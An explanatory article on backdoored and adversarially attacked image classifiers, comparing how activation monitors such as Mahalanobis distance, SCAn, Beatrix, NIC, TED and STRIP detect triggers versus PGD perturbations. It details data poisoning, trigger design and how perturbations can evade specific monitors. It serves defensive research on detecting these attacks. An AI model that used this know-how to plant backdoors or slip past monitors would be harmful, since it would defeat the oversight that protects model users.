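# Detecting gradient-based evasion attacks with runtime activation monitors

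## Backdoors, gradient attacks and monitors that read activations

A runtime activation monitor reads a neural network's internal values while the network processes an input, and flags the input when those values look abnormal. Researchers built many such monitors to catch backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone plants in a model before it goes into use. They have since tried some of these monitors on gradient attacks, in which an attacker uses the model's own gradients to change an input very slightly so that a model nobody has tampered with makes a mistake. In both cases a small change to an input produces a wrong answer, but the causes differ, so a detector built for backdoors may not work on gradient attacks. The best direct evidence on whether it does comes from small image classifiers.

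### A small classifier

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, the paper that introduced backdoors in neural networks, began with a classifier of handwritten digits from the MNIST data set. Its input is a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, so 784 numbers, and its output is ten probabilities, one for each digit. In between come two convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, and a layer of 512 neurons. Each layer does the same kind of calculation:

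a(i) = φ( w(i) · a(i−1) + b(i) )

Here a(i−1) is the list of numbers that the layer below outputs (for the first layer, the pixels). Training sets the weights w(i) and biases b(i), and φ is a non-linear function, which in the inner layers of this network replaces every negative number with zero. The results, a(i), are the layer's activations. One image of a 7 produces 9,216 activations in the first convolutional layer, 2,048 in the second and 512 in the layer after that. Another image of a 7 usually produces similar activations, and an activation monitor depends on that similarity.

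Computing a gradient also requires a loss, a single number that is small when the network gives the correct digit a high probability and large when it does not. The gradient records, for each quantity the loss could depend on, how fast the loss would rise if that quantity went up a little. In training, those quantities are the weights, and the training program adjusts them to lower the loss. An attacker can instead hold the weights still and take the gradient with respect to the pixels. That gives 784 numbers, and a positive number at some pixel means that brightening the pixel slightly would push the network towards a mistake. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) describes the early attacks as using the gradients of training to update the input.

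### Backdoors

Suppose the user of the digit classifier paid someone else to train it or downloaded it from a public collection, and accepts it if it is accurate enough on held-back images. Gu and colleagues showed that a dishonest trainer can pass this check and still control the model. They copied some of the training images, added a small pattern of bright pixels to the bottom right corner of each copy, gave the copies whatever labels they wanted, and retrained the network on the originals and copies together. The pattern is called the trigger. The backdoor, which some papers call a trojan, is the behaviour that the retraining plants and that appears only when the trigger is present.

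One experiment used a single bright pixel as the trigger and tested all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. Error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network without the backdoor, and in some cases slightly lower. In every case, the backdoored network gave at least 99.91% of triggered digits the attacker's chosen label. Checking accuracy on clean images therefore cannot reveal the backdoor, since none of those images carries the trigger.

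In a backdoor attack, the attacker must alter the model before deployment, by poisoning the training data, changing the training code or editing the weights directly, and then put the trigger on an input at run time. According to the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training and test data. Adding the trigger takes no computation and no knowledge of the weights. In a second experiment by Gu and colleagues, a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign made a backdoored traffic-sign model report a speed limit with 95% confidence.

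In later tests, "BadNet" often means a simple version of this attack in which the trigger is a white square in one corner of the image. In *Kill Two Birds with One Stone!*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2025) put such a square on images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and poisoned only 1% of the training set. They also used subtler triggers, including a faint picture blended over the whole image and a slight warping of its shapes. In some backdoors, the trigger works only on inputs from one class that the attacker has picked.

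### Evasion attacks and projected gradient descent

A gradient-based evasion attack changes the model's input, not the model itself. At run time, the attacker takes an input that the model classifies correctly and alters it slightly, in a direction computed from the model's gradients, until the model misclassifies it. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Gu and colleagues compare adversarial examples to bugs in benign models, whereas a backdoor is put there by the attacker.

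*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a simple explanation of why a tiny change can be enough. A neuron takes a weighted sum of n pixels, with weights of average size m. If the attacker moves every pixel by an amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the sum grows by ε·m·n. With 784 pixels, weights averaging 0.1 in size and a change of 8/255 per pixel, the sum grows by about 2.5, even though each pixel moves by only about 3% of its range. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out in the sum.

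Projected gradient descent, or PGD, turns this into a search. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as a rule that the attacker applies again and again:

x(t+1) = Proj[ x(t) + a · sign( ∇L(x(t), y) ) ]

- x(t) is the image after t steps, and y is its correct label.
- L is the loss, and ∇L is its gradient with respect to the pixels.
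- sign keeps only the direction of each entry of the gradient, +1 or −1, and discards its size.
- a is the step size, the distance that each pixel moves in one step.
- Proj takes any pixel that has left the allowed range and returns it to the nearest allowed value.

The perturbation budget, ε, limits how much an attack can change an image. Under the L∞ norm, which measures the largest change to any pixel, the attack can change any number of pixels, but none by more than ε. A budget of 8/255 lets each pixel change by up to eight brightness levels on a scale of 0 to 255.

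With that budget, a pixel with an original value of 100 may take any value from 92 to 108. Mądry and colleagues start from a random point in this range, say 105, and on CIFAR-10 they use steps of two levels. At the first step the gradient at this pixel is positive, so the pixel moves to 107, and Proj changes nothing because 107 is within the range. At the second step the gradient is still positive, so the pixel moves to 109, and Proj brings it back to 108. If the gradient had turned negative after the first step, the pixel would have gone back to 105. The other pixels move at the same time, and the attacker recomputes the gradient after every step because the most damaging direction changes as the image changes. A further clip keeps every value between 0 and 255, so the result is still a valid image.

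The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, is the one-step case. It has no random start and its step size equals the whole budget, so the pixel above goes straight from 100 to 108. FGSM takes little compute and is often sufficient. Mądry and colleagues found that it cut the accuracy of a small MNIST network with ordinary training from 99.2% to 6.4%. But it is weaker than PGD. On a CIFAR-10 network that they had trained to resist perturbation, accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under twenty steps of PGD. The size of a budget has to be judged against the data set. The MNIST result used a budget of 0.3 of the full brightness range, nearly ten times 8/255. Goodfellow and colleagues justify budgets of that order for MNIST because its pixels are nearly all either ink or blank, and people can still read the digits.

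Mądry and colleagues also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. They conjecture from this that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much better. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as arguably the most widely used attack of its kind. This makes PGD a sensible default for testing a model. It may not be enough for testing a monitor, because the loss in the formula has no term for the monitor, and an attacker who knows about the monitor can add one.

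Three other attacks turn up often in tests of monitors, and they differ mainly in what they try to keep small.

- The Carlini-Wagner attack, which Carlini and Wagner (2016) set out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, has no fixed budget: it minimises the size of the change plus a penalty that falls to zero once the model gives the wrong label that the attacker wants.
- DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) introduced in *DeepFool*, treats the model as linear near the current image, steps to the nearest decision boundary and repeats until the label changes, so the total change in ordinary Euclidean distance (L2) stays very small.
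- JSMA, from Papernot and colleagues, ranks pixels by their influence on the output and alters only the most influential ones, on average 4.02% of them in tests on digits.

### What each attacker needs

| | Backdoor | Gradient-based evasion attack |
|---|---|---|
| When the attacker acts | Before deployment and again at run time | At run time |
| Access | Training data, training code or weights beforehand; later, only a way to put the trigger on an input | A way to alter the input; for PGD, also the model's weights or a good substitute model |
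| Effect on the model | Changes the weights, with little effect on clean accuracy | None |
| One pattern for many inputs | Usually | Usually not: a new perturbation for each input |
| What the defender can know beforehand | The backdoor is already in the model, but the trigger is unknown | The model holds nothing to find, but the defender can run known attacks on it |

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Detecting Malicious Examples of DNN Models*, also distinguish backdoors, which use a universal trigger and an altered model, from adversarial examples, which use an input-specific perturbation and leave the model unchanged. There are exceptions to both descriptions. Some of the triggers that Fu and colleagues tested vary from one input to the next. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) shows how to modify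 PGD to find a single perturbation for many images, by averaging the loss over a batch and following the gradient of that average. Like a universal trigger, this perturbation is the same for every input, but it doesn't require altering the model.

Keeping a model's weights secret makes evasion attacks harder but does not rule them out. PGD is a white-box attack, meaning that the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters, but NIST describes two methods that work without this knowledge. An attacker can craft adversarial examples on a substitute model and use them against the target, or can query the target and use its outputs to craft them. Recent query-based methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

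The defender also has different advantages against each kind of attack. Someone who holds the weights can generate any number of PGD examples before deployment and test a monitor on them, which isn't possible with a trigger they have never seen. But a backdoor is in the model from the start, where an inspection may find it, while evasion attacks leave no such evidence beforehand. Fu and colleagues assume a defender who can read every layer of the model and has a small set of clean inputs, but doesn't know how the model was trained or which attack to expect.

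That last assumption is realistic, because a deployed system faces both threats at once. An attacker who has planted a backdoor can still use gradient-based evasion instead. Fu and colleagues attacked five backdoored CIFAR-10 models with six white-box evasion methods, including PGD, and reported success rates between 77% and 96%. A monitor that recognises only triggered inputs would miss these attacks. Models without backdoors are probably more common, and their users need to worry only about evasion. Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to remain a threat even if adversarial examples were eliminated, because networks ordinarily learn to treat inputs with a particular property differently.

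### Monitors and how tests score them

An activation monitor computes a score for how abnormal an input's activations are and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. Defining what is normal requires a trusted set, a small collection of inputs that the defender believes to be clean. Fu and colleagues find 100 images sufficient on CIFAR-10, equal to 0.2% of the size of its training set. Monitors differ considerably in what they compute from the activations. The monitor from Fu and colleagues follows the activations from layer to layer. *TERMon*, a hardware monitor from Sateesan and Dushku (2026), reduces each input to eight numbers, three of them from inner layers, and flags the input when any of the eight falls outside the range learned from clean inputs.

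Suppose a tester runs a monitor on 200 attack inputs and 1,000 clean ones, with these invented results:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack inputs | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Clean inputs | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The detection rate is the share of attack inputs that the monitor flags, here 180 out of 200, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags, here 20 out of 1,000, or 2%. Jin and colleagues call the detection rate the true positive rate, while Fu and colleagues call it detection accuracy and call the false-positive rate the false rejection rate. The detection rate also depends on which attack inputs are counted in the top row. Fu and colleagues count only adversarial examples that fooled the model.

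Even a 2% false-positive rate can produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. If one input in a thousand were an attack, this monitor would raise about 22 false alarms for every true one. A stricter threshold lowers both the false-positive rate and the detection rate, so a detection rate means little without the matching false-positive rate.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a monitor's performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen attack input scores as more abnormal than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half. If three attack images score 9, 7 and 3, and four clean images score 1, 2, 4 and 5, the attack image scores higher in ten of the twelve possible pairs, so the AUROC is 10/12, or about 0.83. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Below 0.5, attack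 inputs tend to score as less abnormal than clean ones.

A monitor can have a high AUROC and still catch no attacks at a low false-positive rate. If one clean image in ten scores above every attack image and the other nine score below all of them, the AUROC is 0.90, but the monitor misses every attack at any threshold with a false-positive rate under 10%.

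## How backdoor monitors score an input

A monitor's detection rate depends heavily on its scoring rule, the calculation that turns an input's activations into one number. Most scoring rules rely on an assumption about what a trigger does inside the network. If a PGD perturbation has the same effect, an unmodified monitor may detect it too.

### The general aim: mechanistic anomaly detection

Mechanistic anomaly detection means flagging outputs that a model produces through unusual internal processes, even when the outputs look ordinary. The idea comes from *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, by the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of finding out what a model knows. The paper's main example is a model that predicts what cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. The model predicts the same picture whether the diamond stays put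 or a thief swaps in a good fake, but it may use different calculations in the two cases.

This differs from ordinary anomaly detection, which looks for strange inputs. A model can process a strange picture normally and an ordinary-looking one abnormally. ARC proposes backdoors as a clean test case because the tester knows that the model contains two distinct mechanisms and can easily check whether a method tells them apart. ARC also expects recognising a triggered input to be far easier than finding a backdoor in a model without ever seeing the trigger.

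*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) defines the task as flagging outputs that come from mechanisms absent from the trusted set, and includes the detection of adversarial attacks as one case. PGD fits this definition less neatly than a backdoor does, because nobody has planted a second mechanism in the model. The perturbation can only drive the model's existing features to unusual values or into unusual combinations. Whether a monitor registers this as abnormal depends on what it measures. Lyons Keenan and colleagues point out that monitors that read activations all assume abnormal processing leaves a detectable pattern in those activations. Their own method, functional attribution, avoids that assumption.

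### Distance from clean activations

The simplest monitors measure how far an input's activations lie from those of clean inputs. The defender runs the trusted set through the model, records the activations of one layer, and calculates their mean μ and their covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each neuron varies and how the neurons vary together. A new input with activations a then gets the score

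D²(a) = (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance. The inverse of Σ divides each deviation by the variance of clean inputs in that direction, so a deviation counts for more where clean inputs vary less.

If a layer has only two neurons, whose clean activations vary independently around zero with variances of 4 and 0.25, the score is a₁²/4 + a₂²/0.25. If the clean activations are also normally distributed, the share of clean inputs that score above t is e^(−t/2), so a 1% false-positive rate requires a threshold of 9.21. An attack that moves an input's activations a distance of 2 from the mean along the first axis shifts them by one standard deviation, so the score is 4/4 = 1 and the input passes. Moving them the same distance along the second axis shifts them by four standard deviations, so the score is 4/0.25 = 16 and the monitor flags the input.

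A Mahalanobis monitor therefore assumes that a trigger moves activations in directions where clean inputs vary little. That is plausible for a simple trigger, since the poisoned training taught the network a response that clean images would not be expected to produce. There is no comparable reason to expect it of PGD, which does not take D² into account and may reach a wrong label by moving activations in directions where clean inputs vary a lot or a little. PGD's budget also does not directly limit how much the activations change. In an exploratory experiment by the research group EleutherAI, a Mahalanobis monitor detected adversarial images moderately well on a standard classifier but no better than chance on a robust one.

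Real layers have many more neurons, which makes small shifts harder to detect. If the activations are normally distributed, a clean input to a layer of 512 neurons, like the last inner layer of the digit classifier, scores 512 on average, with a standard deviation of 32. The 1% threshold is about 590. A shift that adds 16 to the score, enough on its own to trigger an alarm in the two-neuron layer, raises the average only to 528. To be detectable, a perturbation has to move the activations a long way in a few low-variance directions or a little in many.

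Estimating Σ is also difficult. For 512 neurons it has 131,328 distinct entries, and with a trusted set of 100 images the estimated matrix has no inverse. One remedy is to measure distance only along the few directions in which clean activations vary most. In the two-neuron example, this would keep the first axis and discard the second, so the shift that scored 16 would score 0. In EleutherAI's main experiments, which were on language models, the reduced version had a lower average AUROC than the full version, 0.80 against 0.87.

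The threshold of 9.21 also depends on activations being normally distributed, and real activations often aren't. In *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that about 60% of the features they tested in backdoored networks were not normally distributed. A safer threshold is the 99th percentile of scores from clean inputs that were not used to estimate μ and Σ.

### Comparing inputs that share a label

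Several monitors compare an input only with other inputs that the model gives the same label, because a single mean for all clean inputs does not capture the differences between classes. For example, a stop sign with a trigger that makes the model label it a speed-limit sign may look unremarkable among traffic signs in general but stand out among speed-limit signs.

Activation Clustering, which comes from Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, looks for poisoned images in the training data. The reasoning is that a network labels a real speed-limit sign by its own features, whereas it labels a poisoned stop sign by the features of a stop sign together with the trigger. The procedure has four steps:

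1. Run the whole training set through the model and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
2. Separate the images by label, and reduce each image's activations to about ten numbers with independent component analysis.
3. Within each label, split the images into two clusters with the k-means algorithm.
4. Decide whether either cluster is poison.

The fourth step is necessary because k-means returns two clusters whether or not there is any poison. One check is to compare the clusters' sizes. Clean classes tend to split roughly in half, while a class with 10% poison splits roughly into 10% and 90%. Another is the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. Chen and colleagues suggest treating a class as suspect above 0.10 to 0.15. A slower check is to retrain the model without one cluster and see whether it still gives that cluster's images their old label.

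Activation Clustering flags whole clusters, so it can't score a single input. It also runs on the training set, which doesn't contain PGD images. A defender could instead cluster a log of run-time inputs, but this would work only if the attacked images formed their own cluster. PGD perturbs each image separately, so the attacked images may have nothing in common comparable to a backdoor's shared trigger.

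Even some backdoors produce activations that do not form a separate group. In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) showed how strongly an ordinary trigger dominates a traffic-sign classifier. When they pasted the trigger onto random images that belonged to no class, the model gave at least 98.7% of them the attacker's label. They then built a backdoor that works on only one source class by adding training images from other classes that carried the trigger but kept their correct labels. To fit those labels, the network had to combine the trigger with the features of the source class. As a result, the activations of triggered images mingled with those of clean images in the target class, and k-means could no longer separate them.

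The monitor that Tang and colleagues built in response, SCAn, describes an input's activations in the next-to-last layer as a sum:

r = μ_t + ε

Here μ_t is the identity of class t, for example what makes a face a particular person's, and ε is variation such as lighting or expression. SCAn assumes that ε has the same distribution in every class, so it estimates the covariance of ε from clean images of all classes and applies it to a suspect class. It then uses a likelihood-ratio test to compare fitting the suspect class as one group with a single identity against fitting it as two groups with different identities, and reports contamination if two groups fit much better.

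The test depends heavily on batch size. If we knew which inputs were attacks and which were clean, the test statistic would be n·p·(1−p)·D², where n is the number of inputs with a given label, p is the share of them that are attacks, and D² is the squared Mahalanobis distance between the means of the two groups. With 50 triggered images among 1,000 inputs, the statistic is 47.5 × D². With one triggered image, it is only about 1 × D², and any unusual clean image could produce a value that large. Ma and colleagues also describe SCAn as a weighted Mahalanobis distance, and report its designers' estimate that it must identify roughly 50 triggered images before it can reliably detect more. They point out that an attacker may have passed an authentication system dozens of times by then.

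Their own monitor, Beatrix, can score a single input. They designed it for dynamic triggers, which differ from one input to the next and may leave the average activation almost unchanged. Beatrix looks instead at which channels are active together, a channel being the output of one filter at every position in the image. It arranges the activations of a layer as a matrix v, with one row per channel and one column per position, and computes the Gram matrix

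G = v vᵀ

Each entry of G multiplies two channels position by position and adds up the products. Suppose that on a clean image channel A outputs (2, 0) and channel B outputs (0, 2), so their entry is 2·0 + 0·2 = 0. If a trigger makes both channels output (2, 0), the entry becomes 4, though each channel's average is still 1. Beatrix also computes higher-order versions by raising the activations to a power p before multiplying and taking the p-th root afterwards, which gives strong activations more weight. Orders up to four were enough in the tests by Ma and colleagues.

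To score an input, Beatrix compares each entry with the same entry for clean images of the predicted class. It computes the median of the clean values and their median absolute deviation (MAD), which is their typical distance from the median. A few outliers hardly affect either measure. An entry within ten MADs of the median adds nothing to the score, and any other entry adds its distance past the limit it crossed, divided by that limit. If the median is 10 and the MAD is 0.2, the range runs from 8 to 12, and a value of 15 adds (15 − 12)/12 = 0.25. The score is the average over all entries and orders, and a threshold at the 95th percentile of clean scores gives a false-positive rate of about 5%.

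Beatrix should work to some extent against PGD, because it needs no repeated pattern, only a mismatch between an input's intermediate features and its predicted label. A slightly perturbed image of a cat that the model labels a truck probably still has many of a cat's features in the middle layers. But the tolerance of ten MADs is wide, so a perturbation that changes many entries slightly could score zero. Ma and colleagues also stress that, unlike a PGD attacker, the designer of a dynamic backdoor trains the trigger generator and the model together, so the model overfits to triggered inputs and misclassifies them with high confidence. A PGD perturbation may not produce the same abnormal correlations.

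### Agreement between layers

The monitors described so far mostly examine one layer. NIC and TED look across layers, because a misclassified input enters the network resembling one class and leaves with the label of another, and they look for signs of that change.

Unlike the other monitors in this section, NIC (neural-network invariant checking) was designed for adversarial examples. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2019) train it on clean inputs only, and it checks two things. The first is whether the activations in each layer have normal values. For this, NIC uses a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the clean examples and estimates how well a new example fits inside it.

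The second check compares the predictions of consecutive layers. For each layer, NIC freezes the network up to that point and trains a small classifier to predict the final label from that layer's activations alone. It then joins the predictions from each pair of neighbouring layers and learns which combinations clean inputs produce. In a network that recognises animals, an early layer might predict a bat and the next a bird, since both have wings. A change from dog to bird would be much less common. A final one-class model combines the results of all these checks into a single decision.

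Ma and colleagues expect different attacks to fail different checks in NIC. An L∞ attack such as PGD changes so many pixels that the first few layers take unusual values. It has less effect on agreement between those layers, because most early neurons are active for almost any input and their features are still too primitive to predict a label well. With the kind of backdoor they tested, activations look normal until the layer the attacker altered, where the predicted label suddenly changes. If a monitor had only the agreement check, a good result on backdoors would therefore be weak evidence of how well it detects PGD.

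TED, short for topological evolution dynamics, tracks the predicted class through the network without training any extra classifiers. Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Backdoor Detection for Deep Learning via Topological Evolution Dynamics*, designed it for backdoors, including ones that combine dynamic triggers with a single source class. The defender stores the activations of an equal number of clean images from each class. For a new input, TED does the following:

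1. Take the label that the model predicts.
2. At each layer, sort the stored images by how close their activations are to the input's.
3. Record the rank of the nearest stored image that belongs to the predicted class.
4. Put the ranks from all layers into a list, and compare the list with those of clean inputs.

In an invented example with 200 stored images, a clean truck might produce the ranks 4, 2, 1, 1, because another truck is close to it at every layer. A cat with a trigger that makes the model call it a truck might produce 61, 48, 17, 1. TED uses ranks because layers differ in size, so the same distance may mean different things in different layers. The final comparison uses an outlier detector based on principal component analysis. The defender sets the detector to reject a chosen share of clean inputs, such as 5%. Mo and colleagues note that it will reject about that share even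 if the model has no backdoor, which is the usual situation in a test on PGD.

TED relies on the assumption that early layers respond to shape and texture, which an inconspicuous trigger barely alters, so the input starts near its true class and moves to the target class only in later layers. Of the assumptions here, this one seems the most likely to hold for PGD, because it requires only a small change to the input and a wrong final label. By the same reasoning, a clean image that the model misclassifies may follow a similar path and cause a false alarm.

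A PGD image can still pass. An attacker who accepts any wrong label will often get a neighbouring class, and if the model calls a cat a dog, some stored dog may rank near the top at every layer. Ranks can also be unreliable in wide layers. *TED++* (2025) explains that in many dimensions the nearest and farthest points are almost the same distance away, so an abnormal input can appear to have close neighbours in the predicted class. It reports that TED fails on several more difficult backdoors for this reason. *TED-LaST* (2025) adds that a backdoor attacker can deliberately distort the neighbour relations that TED depends on. A PGD attacker would have to do this by changing only the input.

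UniGuard, the monitor from Fu and colleagues, also belongs to this family.

### Blending inputs: STRIP

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses the model's predictions rather than its activations, and relies on the fact that an ordinary trigger works on any image. It makes N copies of the input, blends each with a different clean image, and runs the blends through the model. If the input is a clean 8, blending it with a 5, a 3 or a 0 should produce varied or uncertain predictions. If the input carries a trigger for the digit 7, the model tends to predict 7 for every blend.

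The score is the average entropy of the model's output over the N blends:

H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ yₙᵢ log₂ yₙᵢ

Here yₙᵢ is the probability that the model assigns to class i for blend n. The entropy is 0 if the model puts all its probability on one class, and 1 if it splits the probability evenly between two classes. STRIP flags inputs with unusually low H. To set the threshold, the defender computes H for clean inputs and picks a low percentile, such as the 1st.

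Gao and colleagues explain STRIP in terms of how much the predicted labels vary, but the formula measures how uncertain the model is about each blend. If the model confidently called one blend a 5 and the next a 3, both would have an entropy near zero and the input would look triggered. This may matter most on easy data. With a small square trigger on MNIST, clean digits had an average H of only 0.196, and STRIP missed 1.85% of triggered digits at a false-positive rate of 1%. On CIFAR-10, the clean average was around 1, and the entropies of clean and triggered images did not overlap for the two triggers in the main tests. *MISA* (2021) found cases where blending produced images unlike anything in the training data, and the entropies of clean and triggered inputs overlapped too much for any threshold to separate them.

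STRIP works only if whatever causes the misclassification survives blending, and a PGD perturbation probably won't. In an equal blend of two images, a perturbation of 8/255 per pixel shrinks to 4/255, and the attacker computed its direction for the original image, not for the blend. The perturbed image should therefore behave much like a clean one and receive a normal score. Results with source-specific triggers support this. Tang and colleagues tested STRIP on traffic signs with such a trigger and gave it an advantage by blending only with images from the source class. It still had to flag 54.2% of clean images to catch 95% of triggered ones. A PGD perturbation usually depends even more closely on the image it was made for, though a universal perturbation might survive blending better.

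### Scoring one input or a batch

These monitors also differ in when they can give an answer. Online scoring judges each input as it arrives, so the system can block an output before anyone acts on it. Offline scoring collects a batch of untrusted inputs first and looks for patterns across them. The two need different data:

| Monitor | Data it uses | Can it score a single input? |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | Trusted set | Yes |
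| Activation Clustering | The whole training set; no trusted set | No |
| SCAn | Clean images equal to 1–10% of the training set, plus a batch of suspect inputs | Not reliably until about 50 triggered inputs have arrived |
| Beatrix | About 30 clean images per class | Yes, with an optional batch step that identifies the target class |
| NIC | Clean inputs; 60% of each data set in its designers' tests | Yes |
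| TED | Clean images from every class, for example 200 per class on ImageNet | Yes |
| STRIP | Clean images to blend with the input, 10 to 100 at a time | Yes |

Batches help most when an attack shifts the activations of every input in the same direction. Suppose that clean activations vary with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and that a trigger shifts each input's activations by 3 in the same direction. Over 50 triggered inputs, the average shift is still 3, but the standard deviation of the average along that direction is only 1/√50, or about 0.14, so the shift is easy to detect. Now suppose that PGD also shifts each input's activations by 3, but in an unrelated direction each time. These shifts largely cancel, leaving an average shift of about 3/√50, or 0.42. SCAn's test uses the squared distance between group means, so the trigger would count about 50 times as much as the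 PGD perturbations. An online Mahalanobis monitor would score the two alike, because either shift adds 9 to an input's expected score.

EleutherAI also argues, more generally, that offline detection should be easier when a system has only a few anomalous ways of operating, but may not be easier when every anomaly is of a new type. Its main experiments tested the first case. The group trained language models to answer accurately when a prompt contained one set of names and to follow an unreliable rule when it contained another. The best online score reached an average AUROC of 0.87 and the best offline score 0.94.

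However, PGD perturbations are sometimes related to each other. If an attacker aims for the same wrong class every time, the late layers have to move all the attacked inputs towards that class, and some of the shift will remain after averaging. The same may be true of a universal perturbation. In both cases an offline monitor could do better than this arithmetic implies, but its result would be weak evidence of how well it detects PGD attacks that choose a new direction for each input.

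## What a trigger and a PGD perturbation do inside the network

*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison of how triggers and PGD change a network's activations. Using full knowledge of each trigger, which a real defender would not have, the researchers measured how it changed the activations and then looked for the same change under PGD.

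The models were ViT-B-16 image classifiers, a type of vision transformer. ViT-B-16 cuts an image into square patches and represents each patch as a token, a list of 768 numbers. An extra class token gathers information from the patches, and the model computes its final label from that token. Each of the 12 layers adds something to every token and passes the sum on, so it makes sense to ask in which direction a trigger has pushed the tokens by a given layer.

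### The backdoor direction

The backdoor direction is the average difference in a layer's activations between triggered images and the same images without the trigger. For N images, with a_l(x) for the activations of image x at layer l and x′ for its triggered copy, it is

r_l = (1/N) Σ ( a_l(x′) − a_l(x) )

If a trigger shifts the activations of three images by (3, 1), (3, −1) and (3, 0), the backdoor direction is the average shift, (3, 0). Averaging cancels the part of the shift that varies between images and keeps the part they share. Karayalçin and colleagues computed one version of this direction from the class token alone and another from all tokens joined end to end.

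An average difference exists for any trigger, whether or not the model uses it to choose a label, so they ran two tests of cause and effect. In the first, known as activation steering, they added r_l to the activations of clean images while the model ran, and subtracted it from those of triggered images. In the second they removed the direction from the weights. Every weight matrix W that writes to the tokens became

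W_new = W − r̂ r̂ᵀ W

where r̂ is the direction from one chosen layer, scaled to length 1. After this change no layer can write anything along r̂. These are the averages over the 33 models in which the trigger worked at least 90% of the time:

| Intervention | Images given the target label | Triggered images given their correct label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7% of triggered images | 2.1% |
| Steering, class token only | 67.6% of clean images | 21.3% |
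| Steering, all tokens | 93.7% of clean images | 53.8% |
| Removal from the weights | 6.7% of triggered images | 64.7% |

The steering results need careful interpretation because, in the first layers, the all-token steering vector still encodes which patches a fixed trigger covers, so adding it to a clean image is much like pasting the trigger on. Removing the vector from the weights gives better evidence. This brought the trigger's success rate below 5% for every attack except a blended picture on CIFAR-100, and average accuracy on clean images fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%.

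Although the average loss is small, the loss for a single class can be much larger. In a CIFAR-100 model with a patch trigger called TrojanNN, editing the model reduced recall for what appears to be the target class from 90% to zero. In a model with WaNet, a trigger that slightly warps the image, recall fell from 75% to 14%. The backdoor direction evidently carries some of the ordinary evidence for the target class as well as the response to the trigger. Any image that ends up in the target class may therefore move along the direction to some extent, which affects how to read the PGD results.

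Convolutional networks, the older type used in most of the monitor tests, have a similar direction. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) computed it for the last feature layer of a ResNet-18 with a white-square trigger and moved 100 clean CIFAR-10 images along it. The average probability of the target class rose from about 7% at the start to about 90% at six tenths of the distance that the trigger moves an image, and to close to 100% at the full distance.

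### Where PGD takes a clean image

Researchers first suspected a link between the two attacks because of how backdoored models respond to adversarial examples. Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, reported that in a backdoored model, adversarial examples and triggered images activate the same neurons. Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, ran untargeted attacks, which accept any wrong label, on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. The wrong labels were spread almost evenly over the classes on a clean model, but on a backdoored model most of them were the backdoor's target class, whichever of the ten classes was the target.

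Poisoned training teaches the model to raise the target class's score sharply in response to a small pattern, so an attack that follows the gradient may activate part of that response before it finds another way to change the prediction.

But the drift toward the target class does not always occur. Abad and colleagues ran untargeted PGD, with 20 steps and a budget of 8/255, on backdoored ResNet-18 models and found that images ended up in the target class less often than in most other classes. With a WaNet backdoor on CIFAR-10, only 1.03% of images did. Their explanation is that untargeted PGD crosses the nearest decision boundary, and most images are not near the region that the backdoor uses.

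Karayalçin and colleagues found both patterns. They used the same budget but only five steps. The counts in their supplement, out of 3,200 perturbed images per model, give these shares for the target class:

| Data set | Share if wrong labels were spread evenly | Lowest share | Highest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11% | 11% (WaNet, 1% poisoning) | 59% (BPP, 5% poisoning) |
| CIFAR-100 | 1% | 0% (InputAware, 10% poisoning) | 41% (BPP, 10% poisoning) |
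| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.5% | 3% (TrojanNN, 5% poisoning) | 69.5% (SSBA, 10% poisoning) |

The BPP trigger coarsens an image's colours, while InputAware and SSBA generate a different pattern for each image. An even spread of errors across classes is only a rough baseline, since a clean model may also misclassify images into some classes more often than others. Karayalçin and colleagues note that on CIFAR-100, the BadNet and WaNet models assigned about as many images to some other classes as to the target.

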